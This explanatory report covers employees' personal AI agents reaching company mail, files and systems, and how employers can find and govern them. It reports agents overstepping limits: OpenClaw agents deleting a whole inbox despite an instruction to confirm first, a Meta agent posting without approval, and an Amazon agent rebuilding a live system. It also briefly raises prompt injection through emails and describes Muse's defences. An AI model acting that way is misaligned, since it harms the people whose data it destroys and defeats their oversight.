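# Employees' personal AI agents at work and how employers can govern them

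## What it means to bring a personal AI agent to work

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works in a loop, choosing actions that tools carry out. During 2026 several companies turned such agents into consumer products, and some people who use them at home have started connecting them to their work email, files and business systems. Their employers own those systems and the data in them, but not the agents. Lorica (2026) points out in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* that an employee can give an agent access to work accounts without involving the IT department.

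### One task, done two ways

Suppose an employee in a finance team has to chase customers who are late paying. With a chatbot, the employee exports the list of unpaid invoices, pastes it into the chat window and asks for a polite reminder. The model drafts one using only the text in that window. The employee then checks whether the customer has already written back, changes a sentence, copies the draft into an email and sends it.

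With an agent, the employee writes something like "every Monday, remind anyone more than thirty days late". The agent's software passes that instruction to the model along with a list of tools for searching the accounting system, reading the mailbox and sending mail. The model replies with a request to search for invoices older than thirty days. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then requests a mailbox search for messages from the first customer on the list, a step nobody scripted. The search returns a message that promises payment on Friday, so the model moves on to the second customer. This cycle continues until the model returns a closing report instead of another request.

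An employee who pastes text into a chatbot decides each time which data leave the company, and reads each email before sending it. An agent fetches data from any source it can reach and, unless it needs approval first, can send a customer a mistaken email before anyone at the company has read it. It can also repeat the task later with nobody present. *When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction* (Southern, 2026) describes this persistence in two recent products, OpenAI's dots and the monitoring feature in Google's AI search, which both keep working after the request that started them.

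### Whose agent it is

For an employer's purposes, an agent is personal if the employee chose it, configured it and holds the contract for it. A company-provided agent may use identical technology, but the employer holds the contract and can configure the agent, log its activity and switch it off.

Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, is one example of a personal agent. An employee installs the app, accepts Meta's terms and picks the services to connect. For email, the employee decides whether Muse may only read messages or also send them. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and the user can see a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. These controls are useful, but only the employee has them. An employer whose mailbox Muse reads has no login to Muse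 and no contract with Meta that would let it demand a copy of the audit trail, so it sees the trail only if the employee shares it.

OpenAI sells its dots to both companies and individuals, so they show the difference between a company's agent and an employee's own. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, an index of help pages for corporate customers, includes a guide for administrators on managing who may use dots, which apps they connect to and what they may do with a computer. Those settings don't apply to a dot that an employee has through a private ChatGPT subscription. The same person may well have both. *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* covers a feature that lets people stay signed in to a personal and a work account and switch between them, with separate chats, files, memory and settings for each. An administrator can block switching for the company's workspace, but this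 doesn't change the personal account. It is therefore more useful for a manager to ask who signed up for the dot that is reading the sales inbox than to ask whether the company uses dots.

Sometimes the personal version of an agent is available before the managed one. When the AI company SpaceXAI released its agent, Grok Bot, in August 2026, individual subscribers on its top plans could start the same day, while enterprise customers joined a waitlist. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) noted that the company had not published how the bot would handle delegated credentials, action logs or approval policies, or which of its existing enterprise controls applied to the beta. A managed version followed. *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, from Cursor, the coding-tool company whose cloud the bots run in, tells administrators which company policies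 their employees' bots inherit. SpaceXAI now includes Grok Bot in several personal subscriptions, among them the Premium tier of the social network X, so an employee can get an office agent through a subscription bought for other reasons.

Personal agents only partly overlap with shadow AI, the usual term for AI tools that staff use for work without the organisation's approval. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot is using shadow AI but not an agent. If an employer approves a personal agent, it is no longer shadow AI, but approval does not give the employer control over its settings.

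### Where the agent runs

Which machine carries out the agent's actions decides much of what an employer can see of them.

A local agent runs on the user's own computer with the user's access rights. The best known is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Its users give it instructions through messaging services such as Signal or Telegram, and it works with the files, programs and accounts they open to it. S&P Global (2026) attributes its rise to this "local execution with real system-level permissions". OpenClaw usually relies on an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, so it sends the text it reads on the computer to that model's vendor. The employer's security software might notice the program on a company laptop, but it can't if the program runs on a small desktop computer at the employee's home.

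A vendor-hosted agent runs on the vendor's computers and signs in to services from there. Muse, dots and Grok Bot all work this way:

- **Muse** runs on a virtual machine (a self-contained computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, where Meta also stores the data and credentials for every service the user connects. It can send email, fill out forms in a browser and negotiate bills. Users talk to it as they would in a text thread, and can name it and give it an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).
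- **Dots** live inside ChatGPT. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own; it then works on a cloud computer between conversations and brings results back for review, as described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).
- **Grok Bot** signs in to the websites and tools its user already has, including ones that offer no interface for other programs, and can learn a procedure by watching the user do it once. A user can run several bots and let one manage the others.

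Closing the laptop does not stop any of these. SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* explains that a bot's files, sign-ins and browser sessions persist between tasks, and that all the bots on an account share one computer, with the same cookies and stored credentials. An employee who signs one bot in to the company's customer database has therefore signed in all of them, including any used for personal errands.

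The third place is the browser, where the agent clicks and types in the employee's open web pages. It often uses the employee's existing logins, so it may need no new permission from the company's systems. Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup* lists Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and an agentic version of Google's Chrome. These agents tend to work with little supervision. MIT's *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, put browser agents at levels 4 to 5 of its autonomy scale and chat agents at levels 1 to 3.

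Products move between these places. OpenAI has since dropped Atlas, and its ChatGPT desktop app now combines a built-in browser with access to local files, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. Grok Bot's cloud computer is separate from the user's own, but SpaceXAI also lets a bot run commands on the user's machine if the user enables and approves this. An employer that classifies Grok Bot only as a cloud agent could miss a bot running commands on a company laptop.

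### From shadow IT to always-on agents

Employees were bringing their own tools to work long before AI. IT departments called software that staff signed up for without approval "shadow IT", and the use of personal phones for work email "bring your own device". Companies could largely control the phones because they could require each one to keep company data in a managed, sealed-off area. From 2023, staff pasted work text into ChatGPT and its rivals, and employers usually worried about what that text contained.

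By September 2025, the business professor Enrique Dans was arguing in *Understanding BYOAI* that the comparison with phones had become misleading. People were now bringing in something that infers and learns alongside them, he wrote, and that could take an organisation's unwritten knowledge with it when they left. Dans expected employment contracts to include clauses on personal agents, and companies to set up protected computing areas where the agents could run under agreed limits. The article is an opinion piece, and its picture of expert workers who build and host their own agents fits only part of what followed.

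Experts were the first to use personal agents. Steinberger released the program that became OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It took off in late January 2026, while he was renaming it twice within a week, first to Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic and then to OpenClaw. By early March more than 240,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was still a tool for enthusiasts, and one of its maintainers warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line should stay away from it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described how larger companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and Perplexity, responded by hurrying out agents or add-ons that they presented as safer for business. Some of these also worked on the user's own computer. Perplexity previewed Personal Computer, which runs on a Mac and can access local files. Anthropic added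 a feature called Dispatch to Claude Cowork, the office agent it had released in January. Dispatch lets people start a task from their phone while the agent runs on their computer.

With the vendor-hosted agents, users no longer needed the command line. OpenAI had tried the design in 2025 with a forerunner that, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, carried out tasks on "its own virtual computer". Grok Bot launched on August 11, 2026, Muse on September 8 and dots on September 29. Meta made Muse free for most uses and promised that it needed no technical experience. On October 28, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers reach their dots by ordinary text message. At launch, dots were off by default for Enterprise customers, but Lorica writes that OpenAI switched the default to on in mid-November, so administrators who did not want them had to opt out. By then, according to workplace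 monitoring data that Lorica cites, Muse had touched company data at more than a third of the firms observed.

### What staff gain, and how far they can rely on it

The main appeal of a personal agent is that it can take over dull work. Lorica mentions easy but repetitive jobs such as checking which invoices are overdue and going through incoming bug reports. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) gives similar examples: one bot copies notes from sales calls into the customer database and drafts the follow-up messages, and another processes invoices that arrive by email. A ban alone may not hold because, according to Dans, people who get more done with their own tools also get better evaluations, so they have something to lose by stopping.

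It is harder to say how much time the agents save. SpaceXAI quotes a salesperson on its own staff who feels two to three times more efficient "because it does it without me verifying and reviewing". This is weak evidence of the size of the gain, since it is one employee's estimate in the employer's advertisement. By this account, much of the gain comes from not checking the agent's work, which is sensible only if the agent is reliable.

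Agents can be unreliable at monitoring websites for changes, which is a common task. Lorica reports a nine-day experiment by the research firm AIMultiple in which four agents monitored six websites, and none caught much more than half of the new items. Lorica doesn't say what the sites were or how often the agents checked them, so the result is weak evidence about any particular product. Still, people buy always-on agents for this kind of job, and they can't easily tell when an agent misses something. A purchasing manager whose agent watches suppliers' price pages, for example, sees only the changes the agent found and has no way of knowing about the others.

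*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, published in June 2026 by Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft Research, suggests a reason. It notes that leading models could by then manage single tasks that take a skilled person more than sixteen hours, but waiting requires a different skill. When given something to watch, the agents either checked too often, which uses up computing budget and adds a chance of error with every action, or gave up after a few attempts. The makers of the always-on products released that autumn may have improved on this, though AIMultiple's result gives no sign that the problem has gone away.

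Other failures are easier to notice. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, let OpenClaw agents work on her real inbox after weeks of successful trials on a test one. They deleted all of it, although she had told them to ask for confirmation first. In a post that Fortune (2026) reported, she said she had to run to the computer to stop them. She explained that the agent had lost her original instruction while working on the real inbox. This is a known weakness of long-running agents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses the older parts of a long job and can drop an instruction in the process. A trial on a small inbox would not reveal this fault.

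Company-provided agents go wrong too. Axios reported that an in-house agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and that an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to colleagues who should not have had access. At Amazon's cloud business, an agent with wrongly set permissions deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Owning the agent did not prevent either incident, but it let the company correct the permissions afterwards and read the agent's records. If Yue's inbox had been a company mailbox, her employer could have cut off the agent's access, but only if someone there had known about the agent.

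An employer has to govern a personal agent from its own side of the connection, and at each step it has to ask whether a given measure works on software it does not control. The questions come in roughly this order:

1. How did the agent get into the company's systems, and whose permission did that take?
2. Which agents are staff using now, and with which accounts?
3. What company data can leave through them, and where do the data end up?
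4. Can an outsider take control of an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads?
5. What can the company block or narrow in its own systems?
6. Should it forbid personal agents or offer one of its own, and what do staff need to learn in either case?
7. When an agent has done damage, how can anyone establish what it did, and who has to answer for it?

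## How a personal agent gets into company systems

A personal agent can read a company mailbox only if the mail service accepts a credential from it. Getting one seldom takes hacking, because employees are already allowed to read their own mail and files, and most business services let them give other software some of that access. The permission is then technically valid, even if the employer would have refused it.

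Employees can give a personal agent their access to company systems in four ways. They can approve an OAuth grant, paste in an API key, sign the agent in to a website, or run the agent on a computer where they are already signed in. An employer who blocks one of these may well leave the others open.

### OAuth grants

OAuth is the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. It lets one service act in a user's account on another without learning the password. When an employee connects a vendor-hosted agent to a work Gmail account, the steps are roughly these:

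1. The employee clicks "connect" in the agent's app, which opens a Google page. The link contains the app's client ID, an identifier that Google issued to the vendor, and a list of scopes, which define what the app may read or change.
2. The employee signs in to Google, with a second factor if the company requires one. Google shows a consent screen with the app's name and the scopes in everyday language, and the employee clicks "Allow".
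3. Google sends the browser back to the vendor with a short-lived code. The vendor's server exchanges the code for two tokens, strings that Google will accept in place of a password.
4. The agent's tools attach one of them, the access token, to every request for mail. When it expires, the vendor's server uses the other, the refresh token, to get a new one without asking the employee again.

The vendor keeps a small record for each user. HiveGate's *Per-user Google and Microsoft OAuth for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, shows an example for one Gmail account. It contains an access token that expires after 3,599 seconds, a refresh token, the app's client ID and secret, and a scope called gmail.modify. The software gives the tokens directly to the agent's tools, so the model never receives them. The access token lasts only about an hour, but the refresh token can keep the access going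 for months.

The vendor stores these OAuth tokens on its own servers, as Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026). The employer never handles them, and its usual defences have little effect on them. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), the tokens work without the user's password, remain valid after a password change and are rarely reviewed once approved. Google does revoke tokens that cover Gmail when the user changes the password, but a token that covers only Drive, Google's file storage, keeps working.

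### What three different scopes allow

For example, a finance employee might have an agent that reminds customers about late payments, a mailbox of 30,000 messages, and permission to open and edit 5,000 files in Google Drive, most of them shared by colleagues.

The employee could keep the list of late payers in one spreadsheet and grant access to that file alone. Google has a Drive scope that covers only files the user picks for the app or files the app creates. The agent can read and edit the spreadsheet, so it could still delete every row, but it can't open the other 4,999 files or any mail.

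With a read-only mailbox scope, the agent can check whether a customer has promised to pay, but it can't send, delete or relabel anything. It can also open all 30,000 messages and their attachments, including salary discussions, the lawyer's advice and any password-reset links that arrive. Anyone who stole the token could use those links to try to get into the employee's other accounts.

Full mail and Drive access lets the agent send email in the employee's name and permanently delete messages. It can also read, edit or delete any of the 5,000 files, within the limits of the employee's own permissions. If it misunderstands an instruction to tidy up old invoices, the whole department could lose files.

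The reminder task needs only the spreadsheet, a few dozen email threads and permission to send. Gmail's standard scopes can't limit access to those threads, since permission to read mail covers the entire mailbox. Other services allow narrower access. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026), in *The end of credential sprawl for agents*, give GitHub as the clearest example, because a token there can be limited to reading a single project. How much access an employee gives away therefore depends partly on the service's design, not just on how carefully the employee reads the consent screen.

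### API keys

An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service directly. In many business systems, a user can create one on a settings page and paste it into the agent. There is no consent screen, and the service may have no record of which program the key is for.

Keys let an agent reach services its vendor has not built connectors for. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta, explains that Muse can write its own connectors for any service with an API or a command-line tool. An employee with a key to the company's project tracker could ask Muse to build a connector for it, even if Meta does not provide one.

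An employer that watches only OAuth grants will miss agents that connect with an API key. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) points out that an API key creates no grant, so security teams have to check records of who created keys and each service's audit log, which shows who did what and when. If an employee has pasted the same key into two agents and a spreadsheet macro, its use looks the same in those records whichever of them uses it.

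Keys can also outlast the job they were for. Some services put an expiry date on keys, but without one, a key that an employee made for a one-week experiment still works the following year unless someone deletes it. Zandi and colleagues, who work for the web-hosting company Vercel and are selling a replacement for stored tokens, overstate the problem when they say that these tokens never expire. They also say the tokens can reach everything the agent might need.

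### Passwords and signed-in sessions

If a system has no API, or reserves it for administrators, an agent with a browser can use the system's website as a person would. The employee opens the login page in the agent's browser, which runs on the agent vendor's computers, and enters their password and any second factor. The site then sets a session cookie, a string that the browser sends with each request to show that the user has signed in, so the agent can keep using the site without the password or second factor.

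This route has become much easier to use. Since December 2, 2026, OpenAI's dots have been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. In August, another OpenAI agent, ChatGPT Work, had already gained a cloud browser for sites behind a login (Voorhees, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, 2026). The password manager 1Password offers a service for several agents, including Muse, Claude and dots. The agent requests a credential at the login screen, and the user approves or refuses.

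All these products withhold the password from the AI model, so the model can't repeat it in a chat or type it into a fake website. Keeping the password from the model doesn't limit what the agent does after login. Hutchison (2026), in *Reading List*, praised 1Password's design but noted that the agent can keep working in the account, and that the report under discussion mentioned no controls on what it does there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly explains to corporate customers that a valid credential may let an agent in without determining which actions it is authorised to take.

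A web session also normally has no equivalent of scopes. If a payroll clerk signs an agent in to the payroll site, the agent can do anything there that the clerk can. The clerk may have meant it only to download a payslip summary, but the site receives no information about that limit.

Agents in the employee's own browser don't need a new login. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (October 2026) reported that the extension could fill in forms and send messages in tabs the user already had open. If the customer database is open in one of those tabs, the agent's requests come from the employee's usual laptop and network address, so the database receives little to distinguish them from the employee's own.

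### Local agents and MCP servers

Unless something restricts a local agent, the operating system treats it like any other program the user launched, so the agent can open the same documents as those programs and run tools that are already signed in.

*Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an incident at an early customer of HYPR, a company that sells identity software for agents. An engineer was using an agent for design work on a company laptop, and the agent needed details of the company's setup on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The engineer had already signed in to AWS through its command-line tool, and the agent used that login. The story comes from a vendor with a product to sell, but the mechanism is ordinary, since command-line tools commonly save a login so that the user's other programs can use it without another sign-in.

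A local agent often reaches services beyond the laptop by starting MCP servers, which are programs that offer it tools or data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In a settings file, the user enters the command that starts the server and, often, an API key. The agent launches the server under the user's account, gets a list of its tools and passes that list to the model. If the model requests a search of the company's support tickets, for example, the server runs the search with the stored key. Some MCP servers run on another company's computers instead, and the user grants access through an OAuth consent screen.

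The safety of a stored key depends on how the employee set up the agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, credentials can come from environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts), files, a password manager or a shared store. With the protected store, the agent gets only a placeholder, and OpenClaw inserts the real key when a request goes out to an approved destination. This protection works only on supported paths and, according to the documentation, doesn't replace isolating the program and its network connection. An employer can't assume that an employee who installed OpenClaw has used the protected store or set up that isolation.

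Companies that build their own agents can choose whether an agent acts as the employee or as itself. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, makes this choice separately for each MCP server. For one query, the agent gets a token to act on the employee's behalf; for a data warehouse, it uses its own identity; and for email, a back-end system sends the message after someone approves it. With a personal agent, the employee makes this choice instead of the company, usually without noticing, by lending the agent their own access. The company's records then tend to show the employee's name, which makes it harder to establish later who did what.

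Some products use more than one route. Muse is a vendor-hosted agent, but the Mac app Meta released on September 17, 2026 can also reach local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar if the user gives permission. Columbus notes that the app keeps running after the user closes its window.

### Who holds the credential, and what ends the access

The details vary between services, but the routes typically compare as follows.

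| Route | Who holds the credential | What the company's audit log shows | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | The agent's vendor | The app, its scopes and the time of consent; later activity under the employee's account, often with the app's ID | The employee or an administrator revokes the grant |
| API key | The vendor, or a file on the employee's computer, and anyone else who has a copy | The key's creation and use, if the service logs them; often no app name | Someone deletes the key, or it expires |
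| Login in the vendor's cloud browser | The vendor holds the session cookie; a password manager or the vendor may hold the password | A login by the employee, usually from the vendor's network address, then ordinary web activity | The session expires or an administrator ends it; if the agent can use a saved password, someone must change that too |
| Agent in the employee's own browser | The employee's browser | The employee's normal activity on the usual device | The employee or an administrator removes the agent; signing out stops it only until the next login |
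| Local agent | The employee's computer, including the settings of any MCP servers | The employee's normal activity, plus any grants or keys that MCP servers use | Someone removes the agent and revokes each grant and key it used |

Resetting an employee's password may not cut off a suspicious agent, because API keys and many OAuth grants will often keep working. Deleting the agent's app from a phone may not help either, because the grant remains in the employee's Google account until someone revokes it there or the vendor gives it up.

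A grant can last far longer than the log entry for the original consent, so the entry may also be gone by the time anyone looks. According to Trend Micro, the OAuth log goes back only six months by default on many subscriptions to Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations.

### How Muse stores credentials

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that somebody might take control of the agent through the text it reads. Sheasha describes each user's virtual machine as two separate security areas on one computer. Muse reads mail, browses and runs code in an area called the runtime cell. Even full administrator rights inside the cell would not extend to the rest of the machine. The credentials for connected services are stored outside the cell.

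A program called Sentinel, also outside the cell, sits between Muse and the internet. Suppose Muse is sending a payment reminder from the employee's Gmail account. It prepares the request without the real token, which it doesn't have. Sentinel then allows the request, blocks it or asks the user. If the request is approved, Sentinel adds the real token at the edge of the machine and the request continues to Google. If a hostile email caused Muse to print its Gmail credential, the attacker would therefore get nothing usable. Meta (2026) says the same protection covers passwords that people type into Muse's browser.

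Users decide how much Sentinel lets through. They can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios. Meta executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small step may start approving without thinking, so Muse can carry out lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised. OpenAI describes a similar approach in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), in which the user sets rules and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

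These are serious protections for the user. They also help the employer, because a company token is harder to steal from Muse than from a text file on a laptop. But a request can do harm without exposing any credential. If an employee lets Muse edit a shared spreadsheet and it enters the wrong figures, Sentinel may detect only a permitted edit.

Limiting an agent does not limit the token it uses. An agent's vendor might hold a token for full mailbox access while its own software restricts the agent to reading. A thief who copied the token could ignore that restriction, because Google enforces only the scopes in the grant. To assess its exposure, an employer should therefore check the scopes on its own side rather than rely on the settings in the employee's app. Zandi and colleagues write that vaults made a token "harder to steal, but no less dangerous once stolen". Muse's design does more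 than a vault, since Sentinel also checks requests, but it cannot control a token used from another computer.

The employer also has to trust Meta. Meta's policies forbid it from looking inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE reported that David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told Wired the company technically could. Meta has announced a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. That would prevent Meta from reading the employer's data on the machine, but it wouldn't give the employer access.

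### What VentureBeat built with Muse

In September 2026 the technology outlet VentureBeat tested how much an employee could do with Muse without writing code. The first prompt, of 79 words, produced a working application for tracking sales deals, with a data table, colour-coded stages and markers for missing fields. Six more prompts added data analysis, a briefing feature and a way to import and check spreadsheet files. Columbus reports that the application totalled four deals at $140,000, rejected a non-numeric entry where a number was required, and did not turn blank fields into zeros.

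In a separate test, VentureBeat connected Muse to a live Google Sheet and asked it to add a news item to a tab named "Deal Feed". Nine seconds later Muse had filled in a row with the time, headline, source and web address.

A salesperson could plausibly build such a tool with seven prompts in an afternoon and start keeping real deals in it. A manager might then depend on a sales tracker that exists only inside an employee's private Muse account. Columbus also looked for ways a company might oversee Muse and found no administrator console, no export of records to a company's security monitoring and no link to data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation.

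The test shows that Muse can write to a connected service quickly and without technical help, but the Google Sheet belonged to a personal account with no company systems attached. A company's administrator might have blocked the connection at the consent screen, and its security software might have noticed the new row. VentureBeat didn't test either possibility, and Columbus states that the results don't show whether Muse gets past company controls or how many employees use it this way.

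### The Vercel breach

In the spring of 2026, a single OAuth grant led to a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. The incident began at Context.ai, a small AI company, although Vercel was not one of its customers.

In June 2025 Context.ai released the AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. For Vercel, the suite was therefore an employee's personal agent.

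The attack probably began with a malware infection in February 2026. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the infection to a Context.ai employee who had been looking for Roblox cheats and picked up Lumma, a program that steals saved passwords and sessions. The stolen data included a Google Workspace login and credentials for several developer tools. Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence on such infections, calls it "highly probable" that this infection gave the attacker a way in, mainly because it has no other infection at Context.ai on record.

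In March Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the servers behind its consumer product. In April, using information from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens. By then someone had already used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

Vercel (2026) confirms that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and from there moved into the company's internal systems. Vercel hasn't said exactly how the attacker got from a Google token to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests several possibilities, such as passwords found in email or a shared sign-in, but these are guesses.

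Once inside, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive". Environment variables on Vercel often hold the API keys and database passwords that a customer's application needs. Marking a variable as sensitive prevented anyone from reading it back, but at the time customers had to do this for each one. The official term for unmarked variables, "non-sensitive", is misleading because many customers had presumably left the default setting alone. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately.

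Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read variables marked sensitive (Borecraft, 2026). It also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and two other organisations to check the widely used software packages it publishes, and found no tampering. Vercel first reported that a limited subset of customers were affected, and later found a small number of additional accounts. It hasn't published a total or said in its bulletin what the attacker read in the employee's mail and files, though an "Allow All" grant may have exposed a good deal there.

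Several parts of the story rest on outsiders, and they don't all deserve the same confidence:

- The February infection depends on Hudson Rock. Trend Micro marks it as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention any malware. Trend Micro also had to correct its first version, which had dated the original break-in to June 2024.
- Hudson Rock blamed a well-known criminal group, ShinyHunters, under whose name someone was offering the stolen data for sale. An analyst at Google thought the seller "is likely an imposter", CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reported, and members of the group denied involvement. The seller's claim to have source code and employee records remains unverified.
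- One customer said that OpenAI had warned on April 10 about a leaked key stored only on Vercel, nine days before Vercel announced the breach. If so, some stolen credentials were circulating before customers knew they had to replace them. This is a single account on social media, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew at the time.

The evidence for the OAuth theft is stronger, because Vercel and Context.ai agree that the attack went through Context.ai to a Vercel employee's Workspace account. They agree even though each has a reason to blame the other, and CyberScoop noted that both did.

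Arcade, which sells security software for agents, blames the breach on an old practice, in which an outside application stores powerful, long-lived tokens for many users in one place. Any web service that does this could have caused the same breach. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI agent misread its task or was tricked by hidden instructions. Agents do make such a breach more likely in one respect, because an assistant that works across someone's mail, files and calendar is more useful with broad permissions, which gives people a reason to click "Allow All".

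A company could therefore test an agent thoroughly, find that it behaves well, and still suffer a breach like Vercel's, because the thief used the token directly and didn't need the agent. For the same reason, the employee's caution after signing up would have made little difference. Vercel warned that the attack on Context.ai might have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, and published the application's client ID so that other administrators could check whether their staff had connected it.

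## Finding out which agents staff are using

After the Vercel breach, administrators at other companies could search their own Google Workspace for one known client ID. Most employers, however, don't know which agents to look for or how many of their staff have one. Surveys and monitoring data give a rough idea of what to expect. To find the agents, an employer has to search its own records and computers, and every method misses some.

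### What staff admit to in surveys

One of the largest surveys is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025). It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The workplace results come from the more than 32,000 respondents who were workers. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite the survey's findings that 44% admitted using AI in ways that break their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

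The 61% who had hidden their AI use must be a share of the people who use AI at work, since only 58% of employees do. That means a little over a third of all employees had hidden their use. If the 44% who had broken a policy is also a share of AI users, it amounts to about a quarter of all employees.

Some of those who said they had broken a policy may not have had one on AI. In Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, only 40% of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Those without one may have been thinking of a general rule about confidential data, or guessing. The fieldwork also ended long before anyone could connect Muse, dots or Grok Bot to a work account, so the answers are mostly about chatbots.

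A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, which Canale and Soulis also cite, found that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. Since 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, that is a little under 60% of all knowledge workers.

Surveys from 2026 disagree widely on how many workers use unapproved AI tools. In June, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) put the share at two-thirds. Three days later, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. In July, *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work* (Hale, 2026) put the share of employees using unapproved tools at more than half, and in October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers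 use them every month. But in September, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that almost one in ten British workers surveyed had used an AI tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of.

Part of the gap comes from wording. "Unapproved" includes tools the employer has never considered, while Deloitte asked only about tools the employer had banned or would object to. Office workers also have more use for AI than bus drivers do. But even if only half of British workers had office jobs and all the rule-breakers were among them, Deloitte's figure would rise only to about a fifth of office workers, still far below the two-thirds that Udinmwen reported for banned tools. The rest of the gap must come from how the surveys chose people and asked the question.

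TechRadar, which published the four higher figures, files Udinmwen's story under PagerDuty and the October one under Ricoh. Both companies sell technology to employers, and high figures help them sell it. Deloitte sells advice on AI, so it also has an interest in the results. An employer with 1,000 staff could use these surveys to estimate that either 100 or 660 of them break the rules, and has no good reason to prefer either estimate.

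The figures also cover all AI tools, so someone who once pasted a paragraph into a chatbot counts the same as someone whose agent reads the sales inbox every night.

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) asked 32 senior people at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators how staff were using AI. The interviews ran from December 2025 to April 2026. Participants at 26 of the operators described shadow AI as common, and one estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people used it. The remaining operator had observed none, and attributed this to blocking unapproved tools early. The interviews produced no evidence of agents, only of people typing into public chatbots and reading the answers.

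These were managers' impressions, and managers may not know what their staff use. A review of 107 studies of shadow IT, which Canale and Soulis quote, concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how common it is. The interviews also ended before the consumer agents arrived that summer and autumn, so they can't show how many staff at these operators have one now.

### Why a share of companies is not a share of staff

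Monitoring data don't rely on staff reporting their own use. Lorica summarises data on personal agents published by the security company Jazz Security. Muse handled corporate data at 6% of companies on the day it launched, September 8, 2026, and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% of companies in two weeks. Lorica notes that they had a head start because they launched inside ChatGPT, which 85% of companies had already approved.

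The 39% is a share of the companies Jazz monitors, and Lorica doesn't say how many there are. A single employee is enough for a company to be counted.

If every company had 500 staff, and each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance of connecting Muse regardless of what colleagues did, about 39% of companies would have at least one user (1 − 0.999^500). Jazz's figure is therefore compatible with one Muse user for every thousand employees, or with many more if the users are concentrated in some of the companies.

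The share of companies with at least one user depends heavily on company size. At a rate of one user per thousand employees, about 5% of companies with 50 staff would have a user, compared with over 99% of companies with 5,000 staff. A monitoring firm with large customers will therefore report a higher share than one with small customers, even if the customers' employees use agents at the same rate.

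A report by MIT's Project NANDA has the same problem. It found that workers at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions (Fortune, August 2025). The 90% figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't show what share of workers used personal accounts.

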